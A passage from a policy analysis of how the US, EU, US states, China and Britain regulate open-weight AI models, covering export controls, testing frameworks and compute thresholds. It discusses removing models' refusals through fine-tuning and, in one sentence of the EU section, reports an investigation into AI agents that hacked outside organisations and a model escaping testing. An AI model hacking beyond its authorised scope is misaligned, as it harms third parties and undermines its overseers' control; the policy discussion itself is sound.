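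The second rule is hard to combine with open weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* lists sealed hardware among the protections that users bypass once they can run a model independently. To keep control, the developer would probably have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. Researchers could then no longer examine the model freely, and letting them do so is one of the main reasons to publish it. Models already available without encryption would be unaffected.

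Hardware controls could also be dangerous, because a government able to switch off chips remotely could use that power against political opponents or a favoured company's competitors. Even allied countries might refuse to buy such chips. Gomes therefore wants any shutdown to require approval from several parties, as with the codes that unlock nuclear weapons. Gomes also wants public logs, expiry dates for the rules and seats for civil-society groups on the oversight bodies. These precautions would make abuse harder but would require rival governments to agree on when to act. For now, hardware controls look more promising for monitoring the training of very large models than for stopping someone from misusing a model already on a private computer.

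## US federal policy on open and closed models

No federal rule has stopped a US company from publishing the weights of a general-purpose AI model. In 2024 the government decided to monitor the risks, in 2025 it began promoting open models, and in 2026 it designed a testing programme for closed ones. The two models it forced offline for 18 days in June 2026 were both closed.

### NTIA's plan to monitor the risks

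*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of NTIA's 2024 report to the president, compared three policies: restricting the availability of weights, continuing to evaluate the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or even promoting openness. NTIA chose the second, and wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) divides monitoring into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. The table compares the main tasks with what federal agencies had done by early December 2026.

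| Part of the plan | What NTIA recommended | What agencies had done |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Encourage standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosures | NIST drafted voluntary guidelines but did not finish them; no federal audit requirement |
| Collect | Research the abilities of particular models and ways to reduce their risks | CAISI tested several models, including Chinese open-weight ones |
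| Collect | Maintain risk portfolios, indicators and thresholds | President Trump ordered a classified threshold, for hacking only |
| Evaluate | Measure how long open models take to match closed ones | CAISI estimated a general lag of about six to eight months |
| Evaluate | Keep enough experts in government | CAISI kept a testing staff and signed new agreements with developers |
| Act | Restrict access or reduce risks in other ways | Nothing for published weights; brief export controls on two closed models |

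Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's report and required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Voluntary agreements now partly replace that requirement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first.

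The lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones is probably the most useful thing to measure, because it is roughly how long officials have to respond. In 2026 they took longer than that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Trump signed an order on testing such models on 2 June, and officials finished the details in early August. By then Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights, had already completed Britain's simulated network attack in July.

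Thresholds are the weakest part of federal policy. If the government never says what level of danger would make it act, it can keep monitoring without acting as the danger grows.

### An export rule that left out published weights

Export controls are federal regulations on what goods, technology and information may cross the border (Cremean, 2026). On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended them to AI models. Its rule covered advanced chips and created a new category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. Gomes points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights the developer had published.

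The category applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the rule exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, since requiring a license to transfer a model achieves little when the recipient can download a better one. But each stronger open-weight release could also remove some closed models from control, and a developer could escape the rule by publishing its model's weights.

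Gomes treats this as a paradox. The exclusion is easier to defend if the rule was meant to keep rivals from obtaining the strongest US models, which were closed. Controlling publication would have been a much bigger step, since developers would have needed government permission to release their work to anyone. The rule was never tested in practice, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

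### Promoting open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that start-ups can use these models without depending on one supplier, that academic research needs them, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Özcan and colleagues also note this last view in their account of governments' enthusiasm for openness.

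The plan's practical proposals were modest. They included better access to computing for researchers and start-ups, and an effort to help smaller businesses adopt open models. NTIA, which had earlier recommended monitoring open models, would lead the adoption effort, and the two tasks are compatible. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate leading AI systems for national-security risks, but it did not specify what should happen if an evaluation found that an open model was too dangerous to publish.

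### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview's hacking ability changed the administration's priorities. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mostly about cybersecurity. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models and choose a threshold.
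2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses it and is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

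Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

The text does not limit the process to closed models, so a developer could give the government 30 days with a model and then publish its weights. The important restriction is that the threshold covers only hacking. A model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that basis. This gap is odd for open-weight models, since biological defences may be slower to improve than software.

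Other parts of the order help defend against attackers regardless of which model they use. Trump told agencies to create a clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates fixes, and to make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

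On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. Khawam explains that a letter from the Commerce Department required a licence to export either of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The requirement therefore covered a French engineer in Boston, for example, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

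Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about the way round Fable's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

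Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is a hard legal question. The user receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had generally advised cloud companies that letting foreign customers run software remotely does not export the software. But US rules have long treated disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a model's answer can contain technical knowledge. Because most answers contain nothing sensitive, this argument supports a rule aimed at particular technical knowledge better than it supports a ban on all use by foreigners.

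The dispute ended without settling this. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which included reporting serious jailbreaks to the government faster and providing computing power for the government's tests.

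Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain when similar abilities are available elsewhere. This argument has some support, since Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. But the government also obtained a stronger classifier and several promises before the reversal, so the availability of other models may not have been the deciding factor.

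In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could prevent another worldwide shutdown, but they would do little against misuse because American extortionists would keep their access. They would also cut off foreign hospitals.

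### Why a licence fits published weights badly

A licence requirement works when someone controls the transfer and can be required to get permission first. Anthropic controls every use of Fable 5, so a single letter stopped all use of the model, whereas a developer that publishes weights controls only the original upload.

The choice of chokepoint matters a great deal in Khawam's argument. Chips and rented computing seem the most promising chokepoints, because a foreign user who has downloaded a very large model still needs hardware to run it.

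Export law also makes it harder to stop a release, because it generally excludes technology and software that is already public. The January 2025 rule kept that exclusion for weights. The government would have to act before publication and would probably have to change its rules. Developers could check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, but Just Security objects that this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Identity checks would also fail as soon as one approved user shared the file.

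Export controls on model weights also cannot cover models that foreign developers train and publish abroad. The US government would need other tools, such as sanctions or rules for American companies that host the models. By September officials were discussing some of these options, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare also describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed an industry letter opposing broad restrictions.

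### The unpublished August framework

On 4 August officials previewed the testing framework that the June order required. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that the framework applied only to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open-weight models from US companies were exempt. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be most affected, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

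Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed at the White House, that during the 30-day review the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework would not restrict open models after their release. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national-security risk.

If this account is accurate, the exemption could discourage the staged release that NIST recommends. A developer that first offers a powerful model through an API may face the review because the model is closed, while one that publishes the weights on the first day would avoid it.

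The term "state-of-the-art" causes another problem, which would remain even without the exemption. If the threshold always means the level of the newest closed models, an open-weight model that stays four months behind will never cross it, even after it surpasses the closed model that first alarmed the government. K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's network tests, but OpenAI's best models had moved ahead by then. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking ability would cover such a model. The June order allows a fixed threshold, since it only requires agencies to determine a threshold.

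Officials soon signalled that the exemption might not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), published in The Daily Signal, reported that they had told companies at the preview they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. The following week, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to do so, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Open models would be added once they reached frontier-level abilities.

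Officials had not publicly announced that change by early December 2026, so the last reported position is that open-weight models are exempt and that officials have considered ending the exemption. It is hard to be more certain because the White House had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The secrecy is worse for smaller developers. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the companies best able to influence or prepare for the rules were mostly their larger competitors. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

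### How voluntary the testing is

Participation is formally voluntary, but companies have reasons not to refuse. In June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this request, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, amounted to licensing without a law authorizing it. Ramkumar reports that executives thought skipping the review was risky because a safety problem might emerge later.

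The think tank's strongest evidence is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news", which he probably would not have said if the company had wanted to wait. The think tank also worries about favouritism, since officials could give allies early access or delay a competitor's model without explaining why, but it doesn't show that they have done either. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, review by courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the president.

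The think tank would apply those protections to restrictions on open-weight models too. For these, though, a temporary restriction is useful only before publication.

### Would rules bind only the law-abiding?

Supporters of the exemption argue that US rules would fall mainly on companies that would not have committed crimes anyway. MacCarthy, who wants to end the exemption, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's argument that after a US ban, "bad actors abroad would simply download" the models. American researchers and businesses would obey the ban and lose the models' benefits.

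Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues on strategic grounds that penalising open weights would favour closed models at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Just Security adds that many governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build their own models or rely entirely on closed ones. If American open-weight development stopped, they would probably build on Chinese models.

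MacCarthy replies that most people download large models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a ban on a dangerous model could apply to those companies. Determined criminals might still find a copy, but governments prohibit guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws too.

The comparison with illegal files is better than the one with guns, because a file is easier to copy than a gun. The comparison also shows the limits of his proposal, since users of Civitai moved the models that the site banned to another host. Rules for hosts should work better for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, which few criminals can run without renting hardware.

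MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers remain a gap. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow shared dangers, as the two countries already do against online scams. He would also make safety compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. That might persuade a company that wants American business customers, but it offers little leverage over one that gives its weights away and expects no US revenue.

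A testing requirement is much easier to defend than a ban. If a US developer had to let officials test its model for 30 days before publishing it, honest companies would be delayed by a month, which defenders could use to prepare. The developer could still publish afterward. Chinese competitors would gain little unless the reviews became longer or the government started refusing permission.

### Are removable safeguards worth reviewing?

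The other argument for the exemption is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because users can remove them. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The example doesn't show whether the answer would have worked, but a review of the original model's refusals would have revealed little about the modified version.

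MacCarthy replies that people can also bypass the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody concludes from this that closed models should have no safeguards. This understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both methods and close the accounts involved, while the developer of an open-weight model can't see people removing refusals from the published weights.

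His conclusion still seems right, for two other reasons. Safeguards that a determined attacker can remove may stop people who lack the skill or patience, and they protect ordinary users of products built on the model. More importantly, a review can focus on ability rather than refusals. The June order calls for benchmarks of hacking ability, which officials can measure with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The ease of removing safeguards is a reason to test the model more severely and before publication.

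MacCarthy says mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. Supporters of the exemption can fairly object that required testing then looks like a first step towards a ban on all open models, which he himself calls a terrible idea. He would ban only models that officials had found dangerous, so the standard for failure would matter a great deal. Under a framework as vague as the one Axios describes, a developer could not know in advance whether its model would pass.

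A ban might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before publishing. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption software, which programmers can read and discuss. Model weights are long lists of numbers that hardly anyone could read as an argument, so a court might treat them differently. In older cases about licences to publish, courts have required clear standards, fast decisions and prompt access to a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether the amendment covers weights, but recommends building these protections into any licensing system regardless. A secret framework with an undefined threshold would have trouble meeting these requirements if the government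 made it compulsory.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes avoiding much of this by abandoning export controls and paying more attention to the companies that provide access to models, because they are often best placed to prevent misuse. A host can suspend a customer without the government having to forbid anyone from publishing. MacCarthy makes a similar point about hosts but disagrees about how far the government should go.

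## Rules in the European Union, US states, China and Britain

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on general-purpose AI models. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and calls that company the model's provider. The act has no separate category for open-weight models. A provider's duties depend mainly on the model's release terms and how much computing was used to train it.

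### What a provider in the EU has to check

A provider first checks whether its model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says it does if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A common way to estimate the operations is:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens**

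For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³. The threshold therefore covers models small enough to run on a laptop. Providers of models covered by the threshold must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must normally also write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

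The second check is whether the model is free and open-source, because the act then waives the requirements for documentation and a representative, according to Mondaq. Under the Commission's test, according to PPC Land, the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, and a provider that charges for commercial use does not qualify. Meta's Llama licence would fail because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate one. Collecting personal data from people who download the model also counts as charging for it, unless the provider does so strictly for security. A provider can therefore check downloaders' identities for security purposes without losing the exemption on that ground.

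The last check is for systemic risk, which the Commission presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Above the threshold, an open-source provider loses its exemption and takes on the act's main safety duties. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

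Like the size threshold in the US definition of a dual-use model, a computing threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which used 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, and turning it into R1 added little. The developer of a similar model released today under R1's permissive licence would need only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after identifying the danger.

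### How the Code of Practice treats published weights

The act describes the safety duties only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, gives the details. The code is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the act in some other way.

The code's safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each one, it tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The steps resemble those in NIST AI 800-1, but a provider in the EU can be fined for breaching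 the legal duties on which they are based.

Under the code, safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider plans to release the model, and the code mentions both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Open-weight models will struggle to meet this standard because researchers have found no safeguard in the weights that reliably withstands a capable attacker. A provider that wants to publish a model's weights will usually have to show that the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed the model's refusals. One measure the code suggests is keeping the weights private at first.

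The security rules are more lenient. A signatory has to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them, and not at all if anyone can already download a more capable model. Both exemptions make sense for an individual company, since a thief would gain little. But the second uses the moving baseline discussed earlier, so one careless release can lower the required security for every weaker model.

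The code offers less protection once a model's weights are published. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. This is realistic, but it depends on the assessment before release being right.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French open-weight developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers. Several of the companies that publish the most capable weights had therefore not signed the code, though the act still applies to them.

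### When a modified model gets a new provider

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can also become a provider, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The new provider's duties are generally limited to the modification. If the amount of computing used for the original is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Mondaq.

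Almost all misuse involves far less training than these limits. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, researchers partly restored a model's knowledge of biological threats by training it on about 1/1,800 as much text as it was originally trained on. They would have needed about 600 times as much training to count as its provider. The rule sensibly spares small companies, and criminals would not file documentation anyway. But groups that openly distribute versions of a model modified not to refuse requests usually have no duties as providers either.

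Responsibility for a model can also pass to another company without any modification to the model. A developer outside the EU that supplies a model to another company normally remains its provider when that company builds it into a product for the EU. According to Freshfields, if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company that builds the product becomes the provider instead. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, gave companies based in the EU no right to use the model, though such a clause does more to protect the developer than to prevent misuse.

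### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the provider for access. An order to withdraw the model is much less effective once the weights are published, because existing copies stay in circulation. The office can still penalise a company for releasing a model without proper tests, which may make later providers more careful.

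The office also has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

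The first big test of the EU's AI rules concerns closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Part of the dispute is whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a company's own testing. Nobody yet knows how the AI Office would judge a provider whose open-weight model proved dangerous after release.

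The EU has amended the act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, explains the new timetable. The amendment postpones the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In the act's terms, a system is a finished product built on a model. The ban should therefore be easier to apply to an app that undresses people in photographs than to a general image model that someone has adapted at home.

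### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful models. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the state's law. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table draws partly on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

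| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Frontier models |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; register with the state | Similar to the other two, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
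| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Similar duty to report |

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from California's or New York's rules, or add special duties. Openness matters in only one provision of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they protect their unreleased weights from theft. As under the EU's code, that protection no longer matters once the developer publishes the weights.

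These laws mostly require developers to disclose their own plans. A large company doesn't need permission to publish a dangerous model in California, but it must say how it assessed the risk, and it can be penalized for making false statements or ignoring its own framework. The Illinois audits should make such frameworks more trustworthy, because an outside auditor will check whether the company follows them. However, a company could still pass an audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

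The revenue threshold leaves a gap for open-weight models. Revenue roughly tracks how many people use a closed model, but an open-weight model can have millions of users and earn its developer little or nothing. A start-up or non-profit could therefore publish a model as powerful as a large company's and escape most of the duties.

The fines are also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $100 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is about 3,000 times California's fine for one violation.

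### The dispute over SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stricter law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, make sure they could shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling "critical harms". These included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

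Developers of open models said they could not meet the shutdown duty for copies others had downloaded. Lawmakers largely removed this problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, so the final bill would not have required developers to recall published weights.

Liability was harder to fix. The bill still treated a model as the original developer's responsibility after someone else had fine-tuned it for less than $10 million. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm. Critics feared that this would make publishing a capable model too risky for developers, who could not know what others would do with it. Supporters answered that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety.

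The supporters were right about the legal standard, but this does not entirely answer the critics. Removing refusals is cheap and predictable, so a court could expect a developer to plan for it. The developer would have had little to fear if the model's abilities were harmless even without refusals, but if they were dangerous, the bill could have made publishing the weights unlawful in practice, which was arguably its purpose. Supporters and critics fundamentally disagreed about who should bear the risk when nobody could tell beforehand whether a model was dangerous.

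Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that a law based on cost and size could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, dropped the shutdown duty and the liability for misuse but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Just Security, the backlash against SB 1047 was one reason the Biden administration left open models out of its export controls.

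### China between openness and control

China's rules for AI services apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues describe the Interim Measures of 2023 as focusing mainly on matters such as controlling content and protecting users' rights, and less on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The measures regulate services for the public in mainland China, so they have little effect on someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it in another country.

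Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, addresses the model files themselves more directly. It supports open source but warns that a flaw in a popular open-source model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily adapt published models for malicious purposes. It calls for developers and open-source communities to take more responsibility for security. But it is guidance, like NIST AI 800-1, and sets no level of danger above which a developer should keep the weights private.

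By July 2026 the Chinese government was considering stronger measures. The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included forbidding public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank citing Reuters. President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference nine days after Reuters revealed the meeting. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets Xi as supporting both open source and control, with the balance still undecided. The Jamestown Foundation expected a tiered system in which basic models would remain freely available, officials would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

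### The draft export controls

On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social-media account linked to state television gave three criteria for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or abilities among the world's top ten.

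Much depends on how a restricted model reaches foreign users. The ministry's explanation appears in a Xinhua report by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or lightweight version on a user's device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Publishing it as open source | An export, with an automatic licence or similar relief |
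| Running it on the company's own cloud abroad | An export, which may get the same relief |
| Installing it on other computers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The Chinese approach is nearly the reverse of what the US government did in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. US rules generally did not restrict published weights. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because only someone who downloads the weights receives the model itself.

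An automatic licence tells officials about a release beforehand but will not stop a dangerous one. Officials could later stop granting licences automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. Fedasiuk (2026) goes further in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* and thinks the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download.

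So far, companies have continued to publish model weights. The ministry required them to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it announced the draft. According to the account Stan quotes, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and received permission in that time to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the registration rule took effect.

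The draft also serves two purposes that sometimes diverge. The first is to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to control systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would ban exports of that technology and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. It is unclear whether it would cover a general model that happens to be good at both tasks. The second purpose is to protect China's lead over competitors. A world ranking suits that purpose but does little to prevent misuse, because a model that drops from tenth to eleventh place is still just as useful to a criminal. The ministry also says in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that it plans to remove outdated technologies from the list.

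The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the draft was not yet final as of the latest reports. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency had announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards would be difficult to apply to a published model, because its developer loses control of it early in its life. Until the government publishes a text, it is unclear whether developers will have to do more before they release weights.

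### What Britain has besides testing

Britain tests more open-weight models than most countries but has no law on when a company may publish one. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill that year, probably following parts of the EU's act, but there was still none at the end of 2026. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

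Burnham's principles are those of the proposed Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will seek agreement on the compact while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks would be the most valuable part for open weights, if countries agreed to carry them out before release. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, where most of the important developers are based, but the compact would bind those developers only if their own governments turned it into law.

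British law already deals with some kinds of misuse. The Online Safety Act requires websites where users share content to tackle illegal material or face large fines. Civitai, the image-model site, blocked British users in July 2025 instead of complying. They lost a convenient source of tools, though they could still reach the site by disguising their location. In February 2025 the government also introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Unlike most AI rules, this offence would cover a model kept on a private computer, so the police could act against the person who has it even before finding any images.

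### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a US company with $100 billion in annual revenue publishes a model's weights in January 2027 under a licence that lets anyone use them for free. The model uses 250 billion weights for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Place | Status of the model | Duties for this release |
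|---|---|---|
| European Union | Three times the threshold for systemic risk, so no open-source exemption | Notify the Commission; write the documentation; adopt a copyright policy; summarise the training data; appoint a representative; test the model and reduce its risks; protect the weights until release; report serious incidents |
| California and New York | Less than a third of the threshold | None under SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
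| Illinois | Probably also too small | Probably none under SB 315 |
| China | A foreign model, so the export controls don't apply | None for publishing it; a company that offers it to the public in China has to follow the 2023 measures |
| Britain | No special category | None specific to the release; testing is voluntary |

The reported August framework would also exempt the model at federal level, so the company has extensive duties for the model in Europe but almost none in the United States.

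If the company in the example trained the model for another 8 × 10²⁵ operations before release, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. SB 53 counts this additional training, so the company would have to cover the model in its safety framework and publish a report on it. If the developer were Chinese, the original model would still be below the draft's limit of 10²⁶ operations, but it could be a restricted technology if it ranked in the world's top ten. The developer would then have to register it and, under the final rules, obtain an automatic licence. Its duties in the EU would be the same as the American company's.

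An extortionist who downloads the model and trains away its refusals would become a provider in the EU only if he used more than 10²⁵ operations. He would use a tiny fraction of that, so no AI regulator would have authority over him and only the police could pursue him.

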